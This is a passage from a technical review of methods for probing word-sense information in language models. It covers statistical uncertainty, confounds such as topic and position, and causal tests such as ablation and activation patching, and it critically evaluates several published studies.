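For 94% on 250 occurrences, this is 94% ± 2.9 points, or about 91% to 97%. For 74%, it is ± 5.4 points.

The formula assumes that each occurrence is a separate piece of evidence. Several passages from one novel share an author and a subject, so the probe may get most of them right or most of them wrong. If each document supplies m test occurrences, and ρ is the correlation between correct answers within a document, the interval widens by a factor of about

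√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With five occurrences per document and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √3, or 1.73. The 250 occurrences then give only as much information as about 83 independent ones. If the probe always got all five occurrences in a document right or all five wrong, the 250 would give as much information as 50. The last column below applies the factor of 1.73 to the scores of Cevoli and colleagues. This is an illustration, because their article does not report how many passages shared a document.

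| Word and labels | Accuracy | Test passages | Margin if independent | Margin with five per document, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bark, translation | 94% | 250 | ± 2.9 points | ± 5.1 points |
| bark, human | 98% | 250 | ± 1.7 points | ± 3.0 points |
| shade, translation | 74% | 250 | ± 5.4 points | ± 9.4 points |
| shade, human | 84% | 233 | ± 4.7 points | ± 8.2 points |

These symmetrical margins become unreliable near 100%. For the 98% score, the Wilson interval is a better method and gives a range of 95.4% to 99.1% if the passages are independent. Even with the wider margins, "bark" scores higher than "shade" with both sets of labels, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the test sample.

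Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by bootstrapping whole documents. They draw documents at random with replacement, include every test occurrence from each one, and calculate the accuracy. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the accuracies as the interval. Choo and colleagues resampled groups of related requests instead of documents and got an interval of 92.5% to 95.4% for one probe. Treating all 920 test items as independent would have given an interval of almost the same width, so grouping does not always matter.

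Such an interval accounts for the choice of test items for one trained probe, but not for the effect of a new training set or a different random start. Klafka and Ettinger measured variation between training runs by training each probe 50 times, though they left out occasional runs that scored at or below chance when other runs did well.

When two classifiers have labelled the same test occurrences, comparing their answers item by item is more sensitive than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a probe scores 94% and a text-only baseline 90% on 250 independent occurrences. If the two scores are treated as coming from separate samples, the difference is 4 ± 4.7 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. But if the probe alone is right on 14 occurrences, the baseline alone is right on 4, and they agree on the rest, the difference is 4 ± 3.3 points, which is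 reasonable evidence that the probe is better.

### Accuracy in bits

Accuracy can also provide a lower limit on how much the vectors reveal about the sense. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the uncertainty that can remain when a classifier has error rate e. For two senses, the vectors must contain at least

H(sense) − h(e) bits

of information about the label. H(sense) is the uncertainty before anyone sees the vector, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

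An error rate of 6% gives h(0.06) = 0.33 bits. If the two senses of "bark" are equally common, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so 94% accuracy implies that the representation carries at least 0.67 bits of information about the sense. If 90% of the occurrences have one sense, the initial uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, and the same accuracy implies at least 0.14 bits. Always choosing the most common sense would then give 90% accuracy and a lower bound of 0 bits.

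Sampling error affects these figures too. The interval for independent passages goes down to 91%. If that were the true accuracy, the limit for equally common senses would fall from 0.67 to 0.56 bits.

With K senses, the remaining uncertainty can be as high as h(e) + e log₂(K − 1), because an error leaves open which of the other senses is correct. If all 14 senses of "shade" were equally common, 84% accuracy would imply at least 2.6 bits. If one sense made up 60% of the occurrences and the other 13 shared the rest equally, it would imply at least 1.2 bits. Both figures are higher than the maximum for "bark", whose two senses can provide at most one bit even with perfect accuracy. The lower accuracy for "shade" may therefore reflect more information about meaning, but calculating how much requires the counts for each sense.

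### Recall for each sense

A probe can beat the most-frequent-sense baseline by a wide margin and still never recognise most of a word's senses. Here is an invented test set for "shade" with 250 occurrences and 14 senses:

| Sense | Test occurrences | Correct | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter from the sun | 120 | 115 | 96% |
| Variety of a colour | 80 | 70 | 88% |
| Slight amount | 30 | 25 | 83% |
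| Eleven other senses together | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 250 | 210 | 84% |

The probe's accuracy of 84% is far above the 48% from always predicting the sense "shelter", but the probe gets every occurrence of eleven senses wrong. Its balanced accuracy, the average recall over all the senses, is only 19%. Gaussian naive Bayes is especially likely to combine high accuracy with low balanced accuracy because it almost never predicts a sense with very few training examples.

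Recall for a rare sense is imprecise. If a sense occurs twice in the test set and the probe misses both, the true recall could be as high as 78%, since a probe with that recall would miss both 5% of the time. If the probe misses ten out of ten, the limit is 26%. Researchers should therefore publish the number of test occurrences beside each recall, and collect more examples of a rare sense before concluding that a model fails to represent it.

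## Grammar, topic, position and word form as substitutes for sense

A probe for the sense of "bark" can score well above the most-frequent-sense baseline by using features that only correlate with the sense. "Bark" as a verb nearly always refers to dogs, "tree" often comes just before "bark" when it means the covering of a trunk, and the two senses tend to occur in texts about different subjects. Training adjusts a classifier only to match the labels, so the classifier will use any such difference that the vectors contain.

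Researchers can check whether a cue could explain a probe's accuracy by holding the cue constant, predicting the sense from the cue alone, or testing the probe on sentences in which the cue suggests the wrong sense.

| Cue | Hold it constant | Predict the sense from it alone | Test where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Keep only nouns | Use only the tag "noun" or "verb" | "They barked the logs" (stripped them) |
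| Inflection and articles | Keep only "the bark" | Use number, tense and article | "The barks of several willows" |
| Neighbouring word | Use the same neighbours for both senses | Use only the words on either side | "The dog gave a rough bark" |
| Topic | Take both senses from texts on one subject | Use the passage without the sentence containing "bark" | "The dog chewed the bark" |
| Position | Put the word in the same place in every sentence | Use only the word's position | Sentences with the usual positions swapped |

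Predicting the sense from a single cue, such as topic or word form, shows how much of the probe's accuracy the cue could explain, but not whether the probe relies on it. A better test of reliance is to run the probe on sentences where the cue suggests the wrong sense. If the probe is as accurate on these as on ordinary sentences, it hardly relies on the cue. If its accuracy falls far below chance, it relies almost entirely on the cue.

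A text-only baseline can confirm that the sentences are misleading. In Choo and colleagues' study of user requests, 70 of the misleading requests concerned whether a task needed further processing once the facts were known. A word-based classifier got 44% of these right, compared with at least 83% of ordinary requests. The accuracy of a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97% to 67%, so it also relied on the wording, but less.

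### Grammar

In a test set with 100 occurrences of each sense of "bark", 60 of the dog occurrences might be verbs and the other 140 occurrences nouns. A probe that recognised only parts of speech could label every verb as a dog sound and every noun as a tree covering. It would get 160 of the 200 right, or 80%, without any information about dogs or trees, but it could not tell the two senses apart among the nouns.

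Removing the verbs still leaves other grammatical cues. In the tree sense, "bark" is usually a mass noun, like "water", so "a bark" and "barks" usually refer to the sound.

Grammatical information is easy to find in a transformer. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that probes consistently recover parts of speech from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's vectors using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

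Grammar can also affect which vectors are close together. In *Assessing the Significance of Encoded Information in Contextualized Representations*, Yavas (2024) clustered BERT's last-layer vectors for each word without using sense labels, then looked for what the sentences in a cluster had in common. For ten pairs of senses, Yavas used a linear classifier to predict the cluster from the words in the sentence, the target word's form, grammatical role and position, and the parts of speech of the neighboring words.

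The classifier predicted the clusters somewhat better than the actual senses, with an average F1 of 0.82 compared with 0.76. Ten selected features were enough for an F1 of 0.85. Ten random features scored only 0.39, but that is a weak comparison because most words occur in few sentences, so random features are often absent. A classifier that always chose one of two equal clusters would score about 0.33.

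For "foot", the clusters matched the senses perfectly, and the selected features were reasonable. A number before the word indicated the unit of length, and a pronoun such as "his" indicated the body part. For "ask", which can mean requesting something or posing a question, the clusters hardly matched the senses (0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The features that predicted these clusters included the verb's base form, the sixth position in the sentence, and the words "go" and "and". The same kind of classifier predicted the senses of "ask" with an F1 of 0.81, so the sentences did contain better evidence of sense.

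Yavas's experiment supports the conclusion that a shared sense is often not the main reason why two BERT vectors are similar. This is narrower than Yavas's own conclusion, that BERT's vectors do not capture different meanings as expected. A trained probe can give tense and position little weight if they don't help to predict the labels. The greater risk is that a probe relies on coincidences. The word "other" helped to predict the clusters for "time", although it has nothing to do with the meaning of "time". A probe trained on a few dozen sentences could use similar coincidences, which might also occur in a test set from the same documents.

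### Neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how precisely a word's vector records the words around it. They trained a small neural network to identify a neighbour, from a vocabulary of 8,282, using only that vector. With the smaller BERT, it identified the next word 62.3% of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. The best scores were 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for three. On BERT's input vectors, scores for neighbouring words were only 6% to 12%.

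A probe for "bark" has an easier task than identifying one word among thousands, because it only has to detect a few words, such as "tree" or "loud".

Kunz and Kuhlmann propose that researchers should rule out the "context-only hypothesis", that a probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words, before making any claim about linguistic structure. They argue that the usual baselines cannot do this. Baselines that use random labels or the model's input vectors don't test for information about neighbouring words. An untrained network contains some of this information, but a trained one may preserve it more clearly, so the trained network's higher score could still come from neighbouring words.

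A small training set does not solve the problem either. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to predict the type of grammatical relation between two words. With up to 1,024 training examples, the probes did worse on BERT's sixth layer than on the input vectors, though they should have done better there if that layer represented grammar explicitly. They suggest that the probes first learned simple clues from the words themselves, such as the link between "the" and a noun.

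For word senses, the pattern across layers is some evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. A classifier that only detected adjacent words should do best around layers 2 and 3, where those words are easiest to recover. But Coenen and colleagues found that sense accuracy in the same size of BERT rose through the last layer, and Teglia and colleagues found peaks at layers 10 and 11. Higher layers therefore seem to contain something more useful than the exact adjacent words, though it could still be a mixture of words from farther away. Both studies also used nearest-centroid classifiers rather than neural networks.

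In *FOOL ME IF YOU CAN!*, Ballout, Dedert and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a single misleading neighbouring word. Their dataset has 20 words, each with two unrelated noun senses, so part of speech can't distinguish them. They converted the text to lower case, which removes the capital letter that distinguishes Apple the company from the fruit. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier on vectors from models of the BERT and T5 families.

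All the training sentences used the nouns in typical contexts. For one test set, the researchers added an adjective that usually goes with the other sense, as in "An innovative apple is a refreshing snack". Almost all the models had scored above 90% on ordinary sentences, and F1 was 6 to 11 points lower on these. The misleading adjective changed some answers, but the rest of the sentence usually outweighed it.

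### Topic

Some labeling methods make topic and sense impossible to tell apart. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* describes a toolkit that labels each occurrence of a word by the subject of the Wikipedia article it comes from. "Current" gets one label in physics, another in economics and a third in physical geography. The word's form is the same in every group, so any separation between the groups must come from context. But a model that represented only the article's subject would separate them just as well. The manual acknowledges that an article may occasionally use a word in an unexpected sense. Such exceptions, like an electric current in an economics article, would make good test items.

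*CoRe* (2026) labels words in image captions by the cue words around them. For example, it labels "trunk" as an elephant's if the caption mentions an elephant, and as a tree's if it mentions a tree, log or stump. *CoRe* acknowledges that separating these groups shows only that a word's vector carries information about its context, and treats the comparison between training methods as more informative than the scores.

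Coenen and colleagues changed a word's context directly by joining two sentences with "and". They used 25,096 pairs of sentences from SemCor in which the same word had different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". They then compared the word's BERT vector with two average vectors, one for its sense in the original sentence and one for its sense in the attached sentence.

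| Last-layer vectors | Sentence alone | Joined to the other sense |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to own sense ÷ similarity to other sense | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Occurrences closer to the wrong sense | 2.43% | 8.23% |
| The same, after a projection trained to separate senses | 2.27% | 7.31% |

Attaching the other sentence moved the vector towards the other sense. A random sentence did not change the similarity ratio, so extra length can't explain the shift. The projection helped only slightly, which suggests that the attached sentence had affected the part of the vector that separates senses.

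The researchers conclude that words "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". That is too strong, since nearly 92% of the vectors were still closer to the right sense. The attached sentence also contained the word, so the shift could come from the second occurrence of "went" rather than the topic. Attaching sentences that are about the other topic but do not contain the word would separate these explanations.

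de Sá, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *LANE*, describe a similar problem: language models often overfit to the sentence as a whole and miss the meanings of particular words. The hardest test set by Ballout and colleagues fits this description. It contains realistic sentences with cues to both senses, such as "Holding an apple, I scrolled through news about rival tech companies". F1 fell by 20 to 33 points compared with ordinary sentences.

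These sentences usually contained enough evidence to identify the sense. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, which sense was meant, its performance fell by only about 4% on them. But the drop for the other models doesn't show that their vectors lacked information about the sense. The classifier was trained without examples in which sense and topic conflicted, so its training didn't favor the sense over the topic. Adding such examples to the training set and testing on new ones would show whether a classifier could separate the two.

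### Position in the sentence

A word's position can also become a cue. In encyclopedia articles about trees, for instance, "Bark" might often open a sentence, while a dog's bark usually comes later. In *Lost in Context?*, Wang and Zhang (2022) compared seven models and found that words at the start of a sentence tend to have unusually similar vectors in all of them except XLNet and GPT-2. They suggest this is partly because the first word is next to a marker that is the same in every input.

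One study tested how a word's position affects sense judgments, using pairs of sentences that contained the same word. It classified the word as having the same meaning in both sentences if the cosine similarity of its last-layer BERT vectors exceeded a threshold. Accuracy was 53.5% when the word came first in both sentences, barely better than guessing, compared with 67.9% for other pairs. For example, the vectors for "Raise" were extremely close in two sentences where it had different meanings.

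A small change to the input reduced the problem.

| Change to each sentence | Word first in both | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 67.9% |
| Quotation marks around it | 61.9% | 68.1% |
| "She said:" before it | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| "Document:" before it | 58.6% | 68.9% |

These additions give almost no information about the word's meaning, so the improvement must come mostly from moving the word away from the start. A researcher can check a probe the same way, by adding "She said:" before the test passages and seeing whether the probe's answers change. In a left-to-right model, however, the word's representation still can't include cues that come after the word.

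### What a shared word form does to similarity

Two occurrences of "bark" also share the word itself. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (April 2026), Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much this affects similarity. They examined neurons, the individual numbers that a transformer computes in the middle of each layer's feed-forward network, which follows attention. Many neurons respond to "bank" in both its financial and its river sense. They may simply be responding to the word, although researchers often interpret a response to both senses as a sign that the model has compressed two unrelated concepts into one neuron.

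To test this, Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, each with two clearly different senses, and compared four kinds of sentence pair.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different words | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

The nine models tested ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 2, with 70 billion. Activations were most similar for the same word with the same meaning, followed by the same word with different meanings, then synonyms, then unrelated words. For the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for two meanings of one word and 0.076 for synonyms.

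The researchers summarised the four averages in one ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − synonyms) / (same word, same meaning − unrelated words).

If sharing a word adds f to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds m, then R is (f − m) / (f + m), and the word form's share of the total is (1 + R) / 2. In the smallest GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word form's share fell from 87% to about 65%. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing.

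This is a serious problem for measures that compare different words. A researcher who searched for the vectors most similar to "bank" as a lender might find "bank" as a riverbank before words for other lenders. Ait Hou and Hwa showed that this can be corrected. When they removed 20 directions associated with word form, R fell by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B. When they removed 50, synonyms became more similar than two meanings of the same word.

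Word form cannot explain a high score when a classifier is tested only on "bark", provided every occurrence has the same spelling and tokens. It adds the same component to the vectors for both senses, which can make the gap in cosine similarity look small but cannot help a classifier tell the senses apart.

### Neurons that distinguish senses

Ait Hou and Hwa then called a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for a word's two senses differed by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective in any layer of the smaller models. When a logistic regression probe predicted the sense from each group separately, its accuracy differed greatly between the two.

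| Neurons given to the probe | Accuracy for sense |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% |
| Random | 68.9% |
| Sense-blind | 41.9% |

All three groups identified the word itself about 85% of the time. The selection method probably exaggerates the large difference in their sense accuracy. The researchers do not report using separate sentences to choose the neurons and test the probe. With only five sentences per sense, a normally distributed neuron unrelated to the sense would pass the selectivity threshold by chance about 1.3% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for ten sentences, which is close to the study's average. Chance selections could therefore have inflated the 91.1% for some words.

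By contrast, the 41.9% is suspiciously low, since guessing between two senses would give 50%. The researchers tested each sentence with a classifier trained on all the others. If they chose neurons whose averages for the two senses were nearly equal over all the sentences, leaving one sentence out would move the average for its sense away from that sentence, and the classifier would tend to choose the other sense.

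A second experiment, on the 20 nouns of CoarseWSD-20, gave a much smaller contrast. In GPT-2, the most selective quarter of the neurons reached 89.8%, all neurons together 88.3%, and sense-blind neurons 83.6%. Many neurons that each differ only slightly between senses can evidently provide a lot of information together, so "sense-blind" is a reasonable description of one neuron but not of a large group.

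Ait Hou and Hwa also ablated neurons in GPT-2, which means they replaced the neurons' activations with an average value. They did this at the ambiguous word, with 142 neurons per group and 53 words, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

| Neurons removed | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
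| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons selective for sense B clearly damaged predictions for that sense and hardly affected those for sense A. The result for sense A is less convincing, because removing random neurons caused a change of similar size in the opposite direction. In another test, on held-out sentences, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to words that fit the right sense, such as "loan" after a financial "bank", 73% of the time. Removing the sense-selective neurons lowered this rate by 8 points, while removing the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1 point.

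The contrast was weaker in larger models. Removing sense-selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing other neurons in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion parameters.

The distinction also applies to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features with a single meaning. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word did not distinguish its senses. One feature responded to 232 words regardless of sense. When the researchers edited a fact involving one sense of a word, restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised a measure of selectivity by a small but statistically significant amount, from 0.519 to 0.540.

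### Is context a confound or evidence?

A good objection to treating topic and neighbouring words as confounds is that people also use them to identify a word's sense. Nobody can tell what "bark" means without context, and "tree" in "tree bark" is excellent evidence. In *Context and POS in Action*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) note that context and part of speech often help people resolve ambiguity, and their study of Chinese homonyms found that the two cues interact. If researchers removed every cue from a text, people would fail too, and researchers would learn nothing about the model from a probe's failure.

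The objection is right about cues that bear on meaning, but it doesn't apply equally to all the cues in the table. A preceding number is a reason to read "foot" as a unit of length, and a plural ending can be a reason to prefer one sense of "bark". Being the sixth word in a sentence is not a reason to prefer either sense of "ask". If a probe relies on position or an irrelevant "and", its accuracy depends on a coincidence in the sample.

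A vector can contain good evidence for a sense without representing the sense itself. For example, it could contain traces of "tree", "oak" and "peeling" but nothing that represents what these contexts have in common. A probe could learn from the labels that each trace goes with the same sense, but then the probe, rather than the transformer, would have connected the traces to the meaning.

If a probe is accurate on new documents, the sense can be decoded from the vectors for texts of that kind, whichever cue the probe uses, and the vectors may be useful for labelling more of those texts. Cevoli and colleagues' argument that ordinary text contains enough information to separate the senses of "bark" is also unaffected, because topic and neighbouring words are part of that information.

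Their comparison between "bark" and "shade" is less secure. Homonyms tend to occur in more varied contexts, and Yavas found that sentence features alone predicted the senses of homonyms better than those of polysemes (F1 scores of 0.80 versus 0.72). A larger distance between the vectors for two senses could therefore reflect a larger difference between their usual contexts.

Showing that a transformer combines different clues into a representation of the sense requires sentences that separate the clues from the sense. "The dog chewed the bark" and "The bark woke the dog" both mention a dog, and in both "the" comes just before "bark". A model that uses context on both sides could still distinguish them by the roles of the words. If a probe trained on ordinary passages labelled many such pairs correctly, while a classifier based on word counts did no better than chance, topic and neighbouring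 words would not be enough to explain the probe's accuracy.

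## Whether the model uses what the classifier finds

Even if a probe detects the sense of "bark" itself, and not just the topic or the neighbouring words, researchers have to change the vectors to find out whether the model uses that information.

### Information that a task does not need

A network can keep information about its input that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this by training networks of an older type than the transformer to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then trained probes to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb from the sentence's vector. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For a typical network trained on this set, the probe was still right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained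 on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, again whether or not the training data varied in tense. In an artificial version of the task, the networks only had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, and probes could detect it well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task.

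Transformers also carry information that has little to do with their current answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models that accept images whether a picture contained, for example, a blue sphere. Linear probes on the internal vectors recovered nearly everything about the picture, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention. The scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly contained information that affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. The scores for a larger set of words revealed more about the sphere and, to some degree, about the other objects. A property can therefore shift the probabilities of other words slightly without changing the answer, so a test of whether the model uses a property should compare all the predictions, not just the top one.

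A language model is more likely to use word senses than those older networks were to use tense, because it learns to predict words, and different words tend to follow "bark" when it means the sound a dog makes than when it means the covering of a tree. But this doesn't show that the model uses the particular information a probe finds at a particular layer.

### Removing a direction

A linear probe for two senses has a list of weights, w, and decides between the senses from the weighted sum w·h, where h is the vector for one occurrence. A researcher can remove this direction from the vector:

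h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

If w is (3, 4) and h is (2, 1), then w·h is 10 and w·w is 25, so h′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum is now zero for every occurrence, so the probe can no longer distinguish the senses.

After one direction is removed, a new probe may find the same information in others. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), the position of a model's final vector along one direction almost reproduced the model's own answer about whether a cancer patient would die (the correlation was 0.988). That direction alone ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 85% of the time. After the researchers removed it, a probe trained on the rest of the vector still did so 86% of the time. The rest of the vector had almost no influence on the model's answer, so the probe had decoded information that the model hardly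 used.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the removal. They trained a probe, removed its directions, and trained another on what was left, until a new probe did barely better than always giving the most common answer. They used last-layer vectors from the smaller BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word, which it did about 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

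| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest answer | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
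| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing phrase boundaries did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, although a probe could decode the boundaries easily. Removing broad parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about four for random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used something in the part-of-speech directions. The evidence is weak for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations are also important for predicting words, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions and random removal lowered accuracy nearly as much.

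The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In this test, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which is why it was right so often. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points, while random removal lowered it by 0.4.

The main danger of removing a property is that this also deletes information correlated with it. Suppose one dimension is +1 for a dog's bark and −1 for a tree's, and another is +1 for texts about animals and −1 for texts about plants. The two agree in 90% of passages. A probe that gives them equal weight has the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), so sense and topic disappear together in 90% of passages. If the model's predictions depended only on topic, they would still change, and the researcher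 might wrongly conclude that the model uses the sense.

Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the correct label back to the model and retraining its output layer. If word prediction recovers, the label is enough to repair the damage. For broad parts of speech, prediction accuracy rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%, partly because retraining helps. This check would not work well for "bark", since a label for the sense would also restore the topic in 90% of passages. A better test would use passages in which sense and topic conflict.

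If removal has no effect, the model may still use the sense. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may use information in another form. They may also recover the sense from the vectors of neighbouring words. The model may also have already used the sense in an earlier layer, which is how Elazar and colleagues tentatively explain the result for phrase boundaries. Ablating sense-selective neurons, as Ait Hou and Hwa did, has similar limits.

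### Copying a vector into another sentence

Activation patching replaces a vector instead of removing part of it. A researcher runs a model on "The steep bank holds the water" and saves the vector for "bank" at one layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The local bank holds my money", substitutes the saved vector for the one for "bank" at the same layer, and runs the remaining layers. If the model now predicts the same words after "bank" as it did in the first sentence, the saved vector contained whatever information made the predictions differ.

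Scott and colleagues used this method in August 2026 with three left-to-right models of very different sizes. They started with 190 candidate homonyms and 97 polysemes whose meanings had drifted apart, such as "mouse" and "cloud". They measured the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two contexts, then swapped the vectors. After each swap, they counted how many of the ten most probable next words were also among the ten most probable for the sentence the vector came from.

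| Model | Result for homonyms | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | Distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| | Matching words after swap | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion) | Distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | Matching words after swap | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | Distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
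| | Matching words after swap | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

(The ranges cover swaps in both directions. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two.)

The pattern was almost the same for polysemes, with 93% to 97% of words matching after swaps in late layers. Scott and colleagues conclude that the two vectors become more similar in late layers but keep the difference that determines the output. The results support this conclusion, which is another reason not to rely on cosine distance alone.

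They also report that predictions diverge most in the last layers. To get a prediction from an intermediate layer, they used the "logit lens", which takes the model's final step, where it converts a vector into word scores, and applies it to that layer's vector. They compared the predictions using KL divergence, the average difference in log probability. For GPT-2, the divergence rose from 2.1 in early layers to 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late layers.

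A value of 16.5 means that words predicted in one context are typically millions of times less probable in the other, which is extreme for ordinary text. Some of the late increase probably comes from the probabilities becoming more extreme at both ends. When the researchers compared the word scores by cosine distance, which ignores their overall size, the difference between contexts peaked in the middle layers and then fell for Llama (from 0.65 to 0.55) and Qwen (from 0.71 to 0.61). It kept rising only in GPT-2.

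The patching results for late layers are less informative than they look. A vector in the last layer can affect only the prediction at its own position, so the nearly complete transfer there implies that the researchers measured predictions at the swapped word. The model computes that prediction entirely from the vector being replaced, so the prediction would transfer whether or not the vector had anything to do with sense.

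Swapping in the middle layers is a better test, because later layers can still draw on the original words before "bank". These swaps moved predictions most of the way towards those for the other sentence. The effect in early layers may be close to zero, since the sentences in a pair could share up to 40% of their top ten predicted words before any swap.

Even in the middle layers, the swap transfers the whole vector, including information about grammar and nearby words like "steep". In many pairs, the word also differs in part of speech, as in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards". A noun and a verb lead to different next words for grammatical reasons alone. Restricting the analysis to pairs of nouns would help, as would swapping in a vector from another sentence that uses the word in the same sense. If "bank" from another river sentence changed the predictions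 much less than "bank" from a money sentence, sense would be a more likely explanation for the change.

The choice of sentences also limits the conclusion. Scott and colleagues kept a pair only if, before patching, the model's predictions for its two sentences differed by a KL divergence of more than 1 and shared less than 40% of the top ten words. This left 66 to 86 homonyms and 25 to 36 polysemes, depending on the model. The percentages therefore apply only to pairs with a large difference to transfer, and don't measure how often these models use word senses in ordinary text. A pair for "shade" passed for Llama and Qwen, but the pair for "bark" ("The loud bark scares small children" and "The rough bark protects the tree") failed for all three models. That failure isn't evidence that the models ignore the two senses, because words such as "of" and "is" are likely after either.

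For the logit lens measurements, the researchers used a separate set of sentences and a lower threshold of 0.5. Because they selected pairs whose final predictions differ, some divergence in the last layer was inevitable, but GPT-2's average was far above the threshold.

To check whether a word's position in the sentence could explain the distances, they compared homonyms in Llama with ordinary words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat".

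| Median distance in Llama-3.2-3B | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms in two senses | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Same word in reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

The homonyms were farther apart at every layer, so position alone can't have caused the gap. Scott and colleagues also say that the control confirms "semantic disambiguation", but neighbouring words could produce the gap too, because the reordered sentences contain nearly the same words while the homonym sentences contain different ones. An unambiguous word in two different contexts, such as "the loud engine" and "the old engine", would be a stricter control.

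Finally, they set the activations of one layer at a time to zero. In Llama, the distances between senses shrank by less than 15%, while the divergence between predictions almost vanished. In GPT-2 and Qwen, both measures collapsed when early layers were zeroed but changed less when later layers were. Setting a whole layer to zero destroys much more than word senses, so this mainly shows that results from one model may not apply to another.

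### Asking the model for the sense

Researchers can also compare a probe with the model's behaviour by asking the model which sense a word has. *How Well Do Large Language Models Disambiguate Swedish Words?* (2024) reports accuracies of 82% and 85% for GPT-4o with two kinds of prompt. Every model tested did better when the prompt defined the senses explicitly than when it listed related words, so a wrong answer may be due to the prompt as much as to the model.

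Ciletti (2026), in *Inspicio*, summarises a larger 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues, *Do large language models understand word senses?* The best models, including GPT-4o, came close to specialised systems trained on sense labels but did worse than expert annotators. The models did much better when explaining a word's meaning freely than when choosing from a list, with up to 98% accuracy under the most permissive conditions. In the study by Philippov and colleagues, newer models did about as well as lexicographers on coarse senses.

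These results make it very likely that current models use context to distinguish senses, but they don't show that the models do so using the vector for "bark" at layer 12. When answering a question, a model can use the vectors of every word in the passage, including cues that come after "bark", while a probe usually gets one vector. The probe's advantage is that it learns from labelled examples where a particular dictionary divides the senses. A fair comparison of prompting and probing would therefore use the same open model and the same occurrences of each word, and include labelled examples in the prompt.

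A model's behaviour can also fail to match the geometry of its vectors. Scott and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Capone and colleagues in which models rated how similar two uses of a word were. The ratings matched human judgements moderately well but correlated only weakly with the similarity of the models' own vectors.

### Whether the vectors contain more than the answer shows

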